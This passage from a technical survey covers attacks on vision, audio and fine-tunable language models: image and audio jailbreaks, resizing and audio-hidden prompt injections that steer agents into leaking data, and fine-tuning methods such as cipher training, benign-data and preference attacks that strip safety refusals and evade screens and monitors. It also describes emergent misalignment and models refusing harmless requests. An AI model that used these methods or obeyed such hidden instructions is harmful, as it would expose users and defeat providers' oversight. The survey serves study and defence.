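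Whether the limit matters depends on the attacker. Carlini and colleagues distinguish a malicious user, who wants harmful output from the model, from a malicious third party, whose data an honest user gives to the model. The malicious user can upload a square of coloured static because nobody else has to look at it, but the third party needs a picture that the honest user will accept as ordinary.

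### Early attacks through pictures

An image can carry an attack as legible text, as a perturbation that a person would not notice, or as a pattern that appears only when software resizes the image. Only the first two had been documented by the end of 2023.

FigStep, by Gong and colleagues, turned a harmful request into a picture of text and sent it with a harmless written instruction. The reported attack success rate averaged 82.5% across six open models. The attack needs no gradients or access to the weights. It worked because safety training had taught those models to refuse harmful requests in text tokens, but the refusals didn't fully extend to the same requests in images.

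Other groups used perturbations. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) reported jailbreaks of open models and concluded that developers had given language models a weakness that researchers had failed for a decade to fix in image classifiers. The attack in *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) needed access only to the vision encoder, which makes it considerably easier to carry out because developers often build on encoders that anyone can download. Besides eliciting harmful answers, the "image hijacks" of Bailey and colleagues made a model output a chosen string or leak the contents of its conversation.

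### Whether altered pictures carry over to other models

An attacker targeting a closed model has to prepare the image on open models and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the closed one.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reports the most thorough negative result on transfer between models. The researchers made images designed to get a model to answer many different harmful requests, and tested them on more than 40 open models, including 18 they had built for the study. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and how helpful the answers were. Every image worked on the model it was made for after fewer than 500 gradient steps, whether or not the underlying language model had safety training. None worked on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model.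 An image made against eight models at once took about as many steps and jailbroke all eight, but failed on every model outside the group.

Attacks did transfer between closely related models. Four of the models had started from identical weights and learned from overlapping data. A picture made for one of them raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on its own target. Further training mostly removed the effect. A picture made for a model after one pass through its training data had little effect on the same model after three passes (about 40%, against 30% without an attack). When Schaeffer and colleagues made pictures using eight close relatives of a target, the pictures worked almost as well on the target as on those eight models, except for one target that had gone through a different sequence of training stages.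 They stated explicitly that they were not claiming transfer attacks don't exist.

Two years later, several groups report high transfer rates to closed models. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, altered 1,000 photographs so that a model would describe a different, randomly chosen photograph. They used three open versions of CLIP and never queried the closed models while preparing the pictures. In simplified form, they maximised

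similarity(encoder(source + δ), encoder(target)), with |δ_j| ≤ ε

The full method also compares the picture with captions, uses several late layers of each encoder and favours changes that work on all three versions. In the evaluation, the closed model described both the altered picture and the target, and another language model scored how similar the two descriptions were. A score above 0.5 out of 1 counted as a success.

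| Limit on each colour value | GPT-5.4 | Claude 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 | Average of six closed or commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 52.0% | 40.0% | 53.0% | 47.7% |
| 12/255 | 64.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| 16/255 | 77.2% | 81.6% | 80.9% | 81.4% |

Other 2026 papers report similar results. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7, so the newer version was no harder to fool. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average of 66.7% across three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows the ordinary browser versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude all describing an altered picture of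 a panda as a dog, so at least some altered images still work after whatever processing the applications apply.

These results are compatible with those of Schaeffer and colleagues, because the goal is different. Making a model describe a panda as a dog requires changing the encoder's output. Making it explain how to commit a crime also requires stopping the language model from refusing. Nie and colleagues found that CLIP and the encoders of two other vision-language models represent pictures in similar ways in their later layers, which would explain why errors of perception transfer between models. Refusal depends on how a particular language model responds to the encoder's output vectors, and that response may differ between models. This explanation is plausible but untested, since nobody has tried both goals with both methods on the same models.

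The method has also improved quickly. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested four older attacks on six closed models, and all four scored 0% when success required a similarity above 0.9. Their average similarity never exceeded 0.06, so they barely changed the models' descriptions, and the strict threshold was not the main reason they failed. Someone who knew only those older attacks would reasonably have concluded that closed models were safe from this method.

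An attacker may not need a new perturbation for each picture. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a single pattern that pushes any picture towards the same target. On pictures not used to prepare it, the pattern improved on the best earlier one of this kind by 23.7% on GPT-4o and 19.9% on Gemini 2.0.

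Some companies use these models to moderate pictures, so an uploader who can make a model misdescribe a picture can get prohibited material past it. Nie and colleagues asked two closed models whether pictures contained violence, sexual content, illegal activity or shocking material. Among unaltered pictures that did, GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 detected 65.7%. On altered versions, the rates fell to 9.1% and 1.0%. A model can reason correctly from a false description and still be wrong, and in the main test more reasoning didn't help. Raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to high effort increased the attack's success rate from 64% to 70%.

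### Pictures that software changes or agents read

Most applications shrink large pictures before passing them to a model, and shrinking can reveal content that wasn't visible at full size. In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this on several Google products, including the Gemini web interface and Gemini CLI, a tool that runs in a programmer's terminal.

Shrinking a picture from 4,000 by 4,000 pixels to 1,000 by 1,000 leaves one pixel for every 16. The crudest method copies one of each 16 and discards the rest, so an attacker who controls the copied pixels controls the small picture. Smoother methods take weighted averages, but some pixels still count for much more than others. An attacker can use this to hide written instructions in the large picture the user sees that become legible only in the small one the model receives.

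In the Gemini CLI demonstration, the hidden text led the model to send a user's calendar data to an outside address through a connected tool that had been set to act without asking. The model followed an instruction that looked like part of the user's request, and the attack required neither gradients nor a jailbreak in the strict sense. The attacker does need to know which resizing method the application uses, but there are only a few common ones to try.

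Agents that operate a computer are especially exposed because they work from screenshots, and strangers may have designed much of what is on the screen. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) placed pop-ups in two test environments for such agents. A person would recognise and close the pop-ups, but the agents clicked on them 86% of the time on average, and telling an agent to ignore them did little to prevent this. Wu and colleagues (2024) instead perturbed a single picture that took up less than 5% of a web page, such as a seller's product photograph. This steered shopping and forum agents to the attacker's goal in up to 67% of cases. Both studies tested models that are now two years old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents, but an attacker can still control part of what an agent sees, as a seller does by choosing the product photograph.

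### Spoken jailbreaks

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks into four groups by what the attacker changes. Semantic attacks change the words, acoustic attacks change how a voice speaks them, signal attacks edit the recording, and embedding attacks work on the audio tokens or the encoder's output. A person would hear the first two plainly but might not notice a signal attack.

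The researchers then tested attacks from the first three groups on ten open models. They turned 100 harmful requests into synthetic speech and gave the models no text. The two Best-of-N attacks adapt the repeated-variation method to sound. For these, a request counted as a success if any of 20 versions worked. The times cover preparing the audio, getting the replies and judging them.

| Attack | What changes | Tries | Attack success rate | Average time per request |
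|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 1 | 7.1% | 3.3 seconds |
| Literal | The voice reads out a conventional jailbreak | 1 | 17.6% | 10.7 seconds |
| Narrative framing | The request becomes part of a role-play | 1 | 37.6% | 11.9 seconds |
| Content dilution | Harmless tasks surround the request | 1 | 16.5% | 11.2 seconds |
| Acoustic Best-of-N | Accent, emotion, age, speed and language vary | 20 | 45.8% | 74.8 seconds |
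| Signal Best-of-N | Pitch, tempo, noise and other edits vary | 20 | 22.3% | 58.5 seconds |

Feng and colleagues interpret the acoustic result as evidence of a weakness specific to sound. That may be partly right, but the attack also translated most of its versions into one of nine languages other than English, and translation is a text technique. The signal attack kept the English words and did about half as well with the same number of tries. Repetition must also account for some of both results, since playing the plain recording 20 times would probably beat 7.1% too. Narrative framing achieved most of the acoustic attack's success in a single try, which makes it the more practical attack.

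*Now You Hear Me* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested jailbreaks spoken in voices designed to sound commanding, warm or urgent, and reported a success rate of 98.26% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The attack rewrote each request over as many as 30 rounds. The same attack in a standard synthetic voice reached 89.61%, so the choice of voice added less than nine percentage points.

For a cleaner comparison, the researchers put 520 harmful requests into the same fictional-story jailbreak and sent each one, with identical wording, as text, neutral speech and styled speech.

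| Form of the request | GPT-4o Realtime | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 44.4% | 86.1% | 98.8% |
| Neutral speech | 48.6% | 88.0% | 80.3% |
| Styled speech | 57.9% | 88.7% | 84.6% |

Only GPT-4o shows a sizeable effect, and its 57.9% matches the best of five styles in a more detailed table, so some of the gain may be luck from picking the highest result. The same table puts neutral speech on Qwen at 56.2%, not 80.3%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Qwen's lower rates for speech don't indicate better safety, because about 87% of its failures were replies that stopped early or looped.

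Tone had almost no effect when the wording didn't include a jailbreak. An urgent voice raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini, a difference of a few requests in 300. A test with human speakers showed the same pattern as the synthetic voices, but it used only 20 requests. These results suggest only that tone could help a jailbreak that was already working on these models, which are now old.

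### Instructions hidden in sound

In all of these tests the speaker is the attacker. Chen, Wang and colleagues studied what happens when a user asks a model about a recording that someone else has tampered with. The user might want a summary of a meeting or the name of a song. The attacker controls only the recording and doesn't know what the user will ask.

Their method, AudioHijack, looks for a version of the sound, a, that produces the attacker's chosen reply r across many possible user instructions c:

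minimise the average over c of −log P(r | a, c), plus a penalty for audible change

A further term rewards changes that draw the model's attention to the recording and away from the instruction. Noise strong enough for this would be audible, so the method instead reshapes the sound the way echoes in a room would. The altered recordings score well on standard measures of sound quality, although those measures compare them with an echoing version of the original. A listener would hear what sounds like a recording made in a slightly echoing room, and would normally have no clean copy to compare it with.

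The researchers tested 13 open models, each with 100 user instructions that they had not used to prepare the sound. The attacker's goals included making the model refuse ordinary requests, give false information, pass on a phishing link and misuse tools. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%. The one clear exception was SpeechGPT, at 15% to 42%. It has only 1,000 audio tokens, compared with more than 16,000 in the other two codebook models, so an attacker has far fewer ways to alter its input. The attack was also less effective in longer recordings. Altering 15 seconds worked 97% of the time in a one-minute clip and 58% in a ten-minute clip, but altering 30 seconds of the longer clip raised the rate to 89%.

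AudioHijack needs a model's weights, but this may not protect every commercial model, because some companies sell access to models whose weights, or those of a close variant, are also public. AudioHijack took recordings that had worked locally and replayed them to voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral.

| Goal | Microsoft, Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral, Voxtral Mini | Mistral, Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
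| Refuse ordinary requests | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Give false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Pass on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Misuse a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

For the first two agents, the researchers had prepared the audio on an open version of the same model. For Voxtral Small, they had used Voxtral Mini, which has the same audio encoders but a different language model. The success rates drop, most of all for the phishing link, which the model has to reproduce exactly. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that image attacks transfer to closely related models and weaken as the models become less similar. Because the researchers replayed only recordings that had already succeeded locally, the rates overstate how well an untested recording would work. The researchers reported the problem to both companies.

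An obvious defense would be to find the part of the sound that carries such an attack and filter it out. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, tried to find that part for AdvWave-P, a jailbreak that adds a faint signal to a spoken request. On the open model Qwen2-Audio, the attack raised the success rate on 520 requests from 0.8% to 76.7%. The researchers divided the added signal into eight frequency bands and removed one at a time. Removing the highest band cut the success rate to 5.4%, which seemed to show that the attack depended on that band.

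A band's apparent importance depended largely on where its boundaries were drawn, and the amount of energy in the band predicted it almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.95). With the bands redrawn to hold equal energy, removing any one of the eight left a success rate of only 7% to 16%. The finished signal is therefore fragile, but not because of one critical frequency. An attacker who knows about a filter can prepare a new signal that avoids it. In a pilot with 20 requests, signals confined to a random half of the available times and frequencies still succeeded 86% of the time on average.

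The experiment removed frequencies only from the attacker's signal. A real filter would also remove them from the speech, which could make the speech harder to understand. The signals also failed to transfer between Qwen2-Audio and a second open model, LLaMA-Omni, in either direction.

### Defences and their cost to normal use

Transcription is the oldest defence for speech. If the system turns sound into text first, the provider can screen the text with its existing filters, and the language model never receives the raw sound. However, transcription slows the reply and discards tone, emotion and background noise. Avoiding these drawbacks is among the main reasons for building models that take in sound directly. Transcription also doesn't remove spoken role-play, since the words carry over into the text. Extracting and screening the text in pictures has similar limits. It can catch FigStep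 but not a perturbed photograph, which contains no text to extract.

Feng and colleagues tested two defences that keep the sound. VoiceShield, a separate classifier that screens speech, nearly eliminated literal jailbreaks, from 17.6% to 0.4%, and cut narrative framing from 37.6% to 16.2%. It hardly touched the acoustic Best-of-N attack, which fell from 45.8% to 44.1%. A defensive system prompt did better against every attack except the literal one, which still succeeded 7.3% of the time, and it reduced the acoustic attack to 9.8%. Both made the models worse at their job:

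| Defence | Average success of the five attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 17.1% |
| VoiceShield | 19.0% | 30.7% |
| Defensive system prompt | 7.7% | 46.1% |

Few customers would keep using a voice assistant that refuses nearly half of the harmless requests in such a test. These requests come from a safety benchmark, so the assistant should refuse fewer everyday requests, but it is clear that refusing more harmful requests also means refusing more harmless ones. Feng and colleagues tested no closed systems, whose filters and training may handle both kinds of request better.

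Hidden instructions are harder to screen for, because the recording sounds harmless and the reply may break no safety rule. Chen, Wang and colleagues tried several defences against AudioHijack. Warning the model with examples of such attacks lowered most success rates by less than seven percentage points. Asking the model to check its own reply against the user's request caught 28% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of clean recordings. This check rarely caught attacks that only made the model refuse, since a refusal looks like a normal reply.

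Transforming the input, such as by resampling or filtering the sound, and checking whether the model's output changed detected attacks little better than chance. Hiding some of the audio tokens and making the same check worked better, but when the threshold was set to make the miss and false alarm rates equal, both were 21% to 36%. The best detector used the model's internal activity to identify an unusual shift of attention towards the recording. It found 93% of the attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. When the attackers limited this shift to avoid detection, it found only 69%, and their success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points. As with the probes for forged role markers, only the provider can run such a detector on a closed model.

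Developers can also train a model on attacks, which takes a great deal of data and computing. Feng and colleagues list several attempts for speech. Ordinary retraining may offer some protection too. In experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, attack pictures lost most of their effect as the target model was trained further, so an attack prepared on a public version of a model may weaken as the provider updates the hosted one. This protection is limited, though, because the 2026 results on misdescribed pictures carried over to new releases within months.

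For agents, the more dependable protection is to limit what the model can do if an attack succeeds. Trail of Bits recommended that applications avoid shrinking images, or at least show the user the version the model will receive, and that they require confirmation before any sensitive action. The AudioHijack tests provide limited evidence for requiring confirmation. When the attack tried to make Voxtral Mini, an open model, read a calendar and email its contents, the model often paused for the user's confirmation, and the attack succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 83% and 95% for the two other models. Confirmation adds a click each time and works only if the user reads the question.

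## Fine-tuning through a provider's service

Every entry point so far affects a model's input or the choice of its next token, but leaves the model as its developer trained it. A fine-tuning service lets a customer change the model. Suppose the garden centre wants to stop sending two pages of style instructions with every request. It can upload a few hundred past enquiries, each with the answer its staff would have wanted, and pay the provider to train a copy of the model on them.

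On OpenAI's service, each training example consists of a system message, a user's prompt and the assistant's answer. The customer chooses a base model and, on some services, settings such as the number of passes through the data and the size of each training step. The provider runs the training, often adjusting only a small set of added parameters and leaving the original weights unchanged, and keeps the result on its own servers. The customer receives a model name for later requests and figures showing how the training went.

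Training lowers a number called the loss:

loss = − Σ log P(y_t | x, y_before_t)

As before, x is the formatted input, and the sum runs over every token of every uploaded answer. A token that the model gives a 5% probability adds 3.0 to the loss, and one that it gives 90% adds 0.1. Each step adjusts the weights slightly to make the uploaded answers more likely.

A prompt affects only the conversation that contains it, but fine-tuning changes the model, so it affects every later conversation with that model, including those on subjects not covered in the training data. Someone who uses a harmful system prompt has to send it each time, which lets a filter read it, but the owner of a fine-tuned model can often make the same request without one. A few training steps may be enough to make the model comply, because safety training mainly affects the first tokens of a reply. Other customers still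 get the original model, so the people at risk are those who use the altered one and anyone its owner wants to harm.

### What the provider can check

*Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) lists four defenses a provider can use against malicious fine-tuning. Before training, the provider can run a classifier over the uploaded data and reject the job if the data looks harmful. During training, it can mix in its own safety examples. After training, it can test the model on harmful requests and withhold it if it has become less safe. Once the model is in use, the provider can filter its inputs and outputs.

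*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reports that in July 2025 OpenAI and Amazon screened training data and Google's Vertex AI did not. OpenAI's published rule, quoted in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), was to reject a dataset with too many examples that broke its usage policies, so a dataset with a few could still pass.

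### Openly harmful data

In the earliest attacks, the attacker uploaded examples of the behaviour they wanted. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in 2023 that ten harmful examples could compromise a model's safety training and that even harmless data could weaken it, as recounted by Pelrine and colleagues, who got a similar result on GPT-3.5. In their test, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised the share of answers with the maximum harmfulness score from 63.7% to 89.6%. The test favoured the attacker because it added the opening of a compliant answer to each of the 520 harmful requests.

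When the researchers tried to fine-tune GPT-4 on the same kind of data, OpenAI's filter rejected it, whether they uploaded 10 examples or 100. They then tried datasets with nothing harmful in them, and the filter accepted them all.

| Training data for GPT-4 | Examples | Answers with the maximum harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.8% |
| General instructions with ordinary answers | 1,000 | 1.3% |
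| Sensitive questions with safe answers | 100 | 71.2% |
| Passages from books, to be continued | 10,000 | 34.4% |
| Book passages, then general instructions | 11,000 | 80.8% |

Training on a thousand general instructions made almost no difference, so harmless data isn't dangerous in itself. The last model in the table is the biggest problem for a provider because it would probably have passed a routine safety test. Its rate was only 3.5% when the researchers sent the harmful requests without the opening of the answer.

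Harmful examples could also get past the filter in small numbers. Pelrine and colleagues mixed 15 examples of slanted answers about one politician into 2,269 harmless ones. GPT-4's answers to 20 questions about that politician went from 5% negative to 30%. With 30 slanted examples, all the answers were negative. The 15 examples slanted GPT-4's answers on one subject but did not remove its refusals in general, although the paper's abstract could give that impression. A company that trains on its own users' conversations could pick up 15 bad examples in 2,284 without noticing, whether or not anyone had planted them.

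In another test, fine-tuning GPT-4 on ten question-and-answer pairs got it to give out email addresses. Of the 20 addresses it produced for people outside the training data, ten were correct, but only two of those would have been hard to guess.

The other features that Pelrine and colleagues tested, function calling and document retrieval, involve no training. They built an assistant for a fictional food delivery company and got it to propose, and then attempt, an attack on one of its own functions. An instruction hidden in an uploaded document made the assistant slant its summary, and another made it call a function that transferred money. Hidden instructions worked only when the assistant retrieved the part of the document that contained them. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company set 26 August 2026 as the removal date for the API that offered these assistants, but had planned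 to bring all its features to a newer API. The entry point has therefore moved to the newer API.

### Disguised data

An attacker can evade a screen for harmful text by encoding the text in a form the screen can't decode. Halawi and colleagues did this with GPT-4 in 2024, after OpenAI gave them early access to its fine-tuning service for safety testing. They first trained the model on 20,000 harmless examples that taught it a cipher. They then trained it on 317 harmful requests and answers written in the cipher, along with refusals in ordinary English so that it would still refuse harmful requests that weren't encoded.

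The finished model acted on 99.4% of harmful requests in the cipher and on none in plain English. All the provider's checks failed because the harmful content was hidden in the cipher. The training data looked like random letters, the model passed safety tests in English, and the filters on its inputs and outputs received only cipher text. The model was less capable when using the cipher, though it still beat large open models of the time on a set of science questions. The first stage of training alone took about 21 million tokens.

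This attack has become less effective because its strange text makes it easier to detect. Davies and colleagues recreated it on GPT-4o, along with a variant that hides the message in verse, and added a monitor that checked whether each exchange looked unusual. The monitor, GPT-4o's own refusals and a check for policy violations together blocked between 66% and 77% of the exchanges. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could often work out the hidden message.

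Weaker models can't learn the cipher. *Attack via Overfitting* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025) tested the method on ten models. It succeeded on 62% of requests for GPT-4o and 72% for GPT-4.1, but on less than 4% for each of the other eight. More capable models are easier to attack this way, but they also make better monitors.

### Harmless data

The training data in the attacks of October 2025 and May 2026 contains nothing harmful, even in disguise, for the screen to detect. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned a model on ten everyday questions in two rounds. The first round trained it to refuse all ten in the same words, and it came to refuse nearly everything. The second round paired the same questions with normal, helpful answers, which removed both the blanket refusal and the model's original refusals.

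The attack succeeded on an average of 94.8% of harmful requests across ten models, close to the 97.3% reached with openly harmful data in the same tests. The rate for GPT-4o was 97.5%. Without the first round, the rate on Llama-2-7B fell from 92.6% to 4.4%, since training on ten ordinary answers hardly changes a model that would have given them anyway.

Xie and colleagues explain the result through the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights. A model trained to refuse everything is unstable, in that small changes to its weights have large effects. Training it on harmless answers moves the weights in a similar direction to training it on harmful ones, because both move the model away from refusing. The attack also got round the fine-tuning objective that Qi and colleagues designed to protect the first few tokens of a reply, succeeding 92.1% of the time on Llama-2-7B with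 that defence active in both rounds.

The attack is less dependable than these figures suggest. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that its settings have to suit each model. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) reran it on Llama-3.1 8B and got 10% at best. Xie and colleagues had reported 95% for the slightly older Llama-3 8B, but the two groups used different test sets, judges and training settings. By April 2026, OpenAI's service was also consistently blocking the attack on the GPT-4.1 models, though it still ran the jobs on GPT-4o. Yoon and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had learned to recognise the pattern.

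#### Training on preferences

Yoon and colleagues' own attack uses a different kind of training, which OpenAI also sold. In direct preference optimisation, or DPO, the customer uploads pairs of answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Let y⁺ be the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. Training widens the gap between them, compared with the gap in the original model:

margin = log [P(y⁺ | x) / P(y⁻ | x)] − log [P_original(y⁺ | x) / P_original(y⁻ | x)]

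loss = −log σ(β × margin)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The researchers uploaded ten pairs, the minimum OpenAI accepted. Each pair had a harmless prompt, a helpful answer marked as better and a refusal marked as worse.

Suppose the model starts with a 90% chance of giving the helpful answer and a 9% chance of refusing, a ratio of 10. Making the helpful answer certain would raise that ratio by only a ninth, while making the refusal a hundred times rarer would multiply it by a hundred. Training raises the ratio by making the refusal rarer. In Llama-3.1 8B, refusals of unseen harmful requests became less likely in step with the refusals in the training data.

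They tested the result on 300 harmful requests, with five replies to each. The rates before training follow from the increases they report.

| Model | Attack success before training | Attack success after training | Cost of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.9% | 59.1% | $1.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.6% | 70.2% | $1.70 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 9.8% | 54.8% | $0.30 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 5.9% | 81.7% | $0.10 |

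When the researchers replaced the rejected refusals with other poor answers, the rate on GPT-4o was only 21%, which supports their account of the mechanism. The trained models kept most of their ability. GPT-4o improved at school mathematics but got worse at following detailed instructions.

OpenAI accepted these jobs and had no obvious grounds to refuse them. Many honest customers want a model that stops refusing harmless requests, and they would upload similar data. Yoon and colleagues asked five strong models to look for hidden bad intent in the examples. Four flagged none, and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 8%. The same five models flagged between 62% and 100% of the data from Xie and colleagues' attack.

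### Jailbreak-tuning

In July 2025, Murphy and colleagues returned to openly harmful examples, relying on the screen to accept a dataset that contained only a few. They used 100, about 2% of an otherwise harmless dataset. They added a jailbreak to each harmful request and used the same jailbreak on the fine-tuned model. The training teaches the model to comply with harmful requests that include that jailbreak.

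They attacked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. Each job cost $50 on average and took between one and a half and four hours. They scored answers from 0 to 1 for willingness and apparent quality. Models trained on the most effective jailbreaks, which set a model's helpfulness against its caution, scored 0.8 or more. A set of strong jailbreaks used only as prompts scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the others. On GPT-4, jailbreak-tuning also produced a more harmful model than either of the disguises that Halawi and colleagues tried.

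The addition can be an innocent instruction about style instead of a jailbreak. GPT-4o scored about 0.35 after training on the plain harmful examples and 0.7 or more when each example included such an instruction. Murphy and colleagues can't fully explain this, and the effect was inconsistent on the smaller open models they tried.

OpenAI's and Amazon's screens limited the attack but did not stop it. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, where Google had no screen, training on only harmful examples raised the score about 50 points out of 100 above the result for the 2% mixture. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the gain was only 10 to 20 points, because the 2% mixture had already produced most of the increase. A screening threshold that protects one model may therefore be too loose for its successor.

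The scores measure how direct and convincing an answer is, and nobody checked whether the answers were right. Three of the four OpenAI models tested for general knowledge did about as well after jailbreak-tuning as before, so a loss of ability is unlikely to have made the answers useless.

### Why no screen of single examples is enough

A better screen might stop each of the attacks described so far, but Davies and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that no screen that judges one example at a time can be enough. Their argument has four steps.

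1. A useful service has to accept some harmless requests that contain harmful text, since people need to translate, summarise and moderate such text.
2. A model's harmless replies to these requests vary, and none of the variants looks suspicious.
3. Training can tie this variation to information the customer wants, such as which answer to a harmful question is correct.
4. The tie exists only in the pattern across many examples. Each one, taken alone, is something the original model might well have written.

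A perfect judge of single examples would find nothing wrong in the training data or in any single exchange with the finished model, because the harm is hidden in a code that the customer knows and the judge doesn't.

To test this, the researchers trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's service on multiple-choice questions about explosives and copyright violation, and the data passed OpenAI's screen. The model conveyed the right answer to 98% of new questions on explosives and all of those on copyright. Guessing would give about 25% if each question has four options. When they added their own monitors for policy violations and suspicious behaviour, these rates stayed between 82% and 100%.

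The argument is sound, but the channel carries little information per reply. A reply with k distinguishable variants can carry at most log₂ k bits, so four variants carry two bits, enough to answer one question with four options. A page of text holds perhaps 2,000 bits even when compressed, so sending it at that rate would take about a thousand exchanges. Davies and colleagues sketched a version for free-form answers but did not test it, and they say their attack is not the most practical one.

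A provider could try to counter the first step by banning harmful text from training data. But when the researchers trained only on harmless questions, the model still conveyed between 69% and 98% of the answers before any monitoring. The provider would also have to ban harmful text when the model is used after training, which would affect every customer who moderates or translates such text. To counter the second step, the provider could have another model reword each reply. This would disrupt a code based on phrasing, but the researchers also made the attack work through differences in content, which rewording is supposed to preserve.

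#### Checks beyond single examples

The argument doesn't rule out defences that examine something other than single examples. Auditing the trained model is the most promising of these against the simpler attacks. After preference training, GPT-4.1 answered 70% of harmful requests with no special wording, so even a short test would expose it. The test doesn't require knowing the customer's intentions, which screening preference data fails to establish. Auditing is much less effective against a model that misbehaves only when given a cue. The cipher model refused every harmful request in English, and a jailbreak-tuned model may respond fully only to its own jailbreak, which the auditor would have to guess.

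Monitoring how the model is used covers part of that gap. The models trained on harmless data give their harmful answers in plain language, which an output filter can catch. Yoon and colleagues recommend such filters as a last line of defence, but note that they add to the cost of every reply and depend on the classifier's accuracy. Davies and colleagues' method evades filters that check one exchange at a time. A monitor that compared many exchanges might detect the code, but GPT-4o-mini could learn nine interchangeable variants for each answer, which would make the pattern harder to see.

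A provider can also limit who may fine-tune its models. A customer with a known identity and a contract has more to lose from misuse than someone with a new account and little money at stake. But these limits do not stop approved customers from damaging a model by accident, or their users from tampering with the training data.

In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) paired attacks and defences from before, during and after training, and found that a defence designed for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another.

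### Safety lost by accident

The data in the preference attack looks like an honest customer's data, so an honest customer might do the same damage. Yoon and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1 8B on harmless prompts that it had wrongly refused. Wrongful refusals fell from 8.8% to 0.4% on a set of 250 safe prompts, which included the training prompts. The success rate on harmful requests rose from 11.3% to 87.3%, which a customer who checked only for wrongful refusals would have missed.

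In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied when harmless training has this effect. They took ordinary instructions, rewrote them so that the model tended to refuse, and kept the original harmless answers as the training target. They trained three small open models on 1,000 such examples and scored replies to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). On one standard set of requests, scores ranged from 2.1 to 2.8. Training on the original instructions with the same answers left scores at 1.0–1.1, while training on openly harmful data raised them to 4.6–4.7.

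In their account, the model learns to stop refusing harmless requests and then stops refusing harmful ones too. This happens only if the model initially refuses many of the training requests and has no easy way to tell them apart from other requests. The researchers showed that the second condition matters by adding four alarming words to each harmless instruction. When they scattered the words through the instruction, the model initially refused 91% of the training requests, and after training it complied with 69% of harmful requests. When they put the same words at the end, it initially refused 94% but later complied with only 5%. It had apparently learned to ignore the end of the instruction while keeping its general habit of refusing. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gap between 69% and 5% is too large to dismiss.

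This account would explain why, in the older results, fine-tuning on a thousand general instructions hardly changed GPT-4, while fine-tuning on a hundred sensitive questions with safe answers undid most of its refusals. GPT-4 may well have tended to refuse many of the sensitive questions, though Pelrine and colleagues didn't measure that.

Xie and colleagues trained ten models on 52,000 general instructions as a control, and the models then answered 39% of harmful requests on average. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of the same collection and saw almost no loss of safety. The amount of training is the obvious difference, but the models and judges also differed, so it is unclear how much ordinary data is safe. If a garden centre fine-tunes a model on a few hundred questions about watering, the data is probably harmless. If the data is full of questions about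 weedkillers and poisonous plants, which a cautious model might refuse to answer, it is worth testing the model's safety afterwards.

Training can also go wrong in a way that a test with harmful requests might miss. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models went on to give hostile or deceptive answers to innocent questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Such a model can harm a user who asks for nothing harmful, whereas a model that has lost its refusals is dangerous mainly to the targets of people who ask it for harmful help. A provider would therefore have to test for emergent misalignment with ordinary questions. Murphy and colleagues note that the effect was far greater when the prompt contained a trigger from the training data, which fits their own finding about added instructions. A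 content screen is unlikely to predict the misalignment, because faulty code can look like the work of a careless programmer.

### Training losses as a leak

A fine-tuning service also returns information that attackers can use. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used the losses that Google's service reported during training to attack Gemini models that nobody had fine-tuned.

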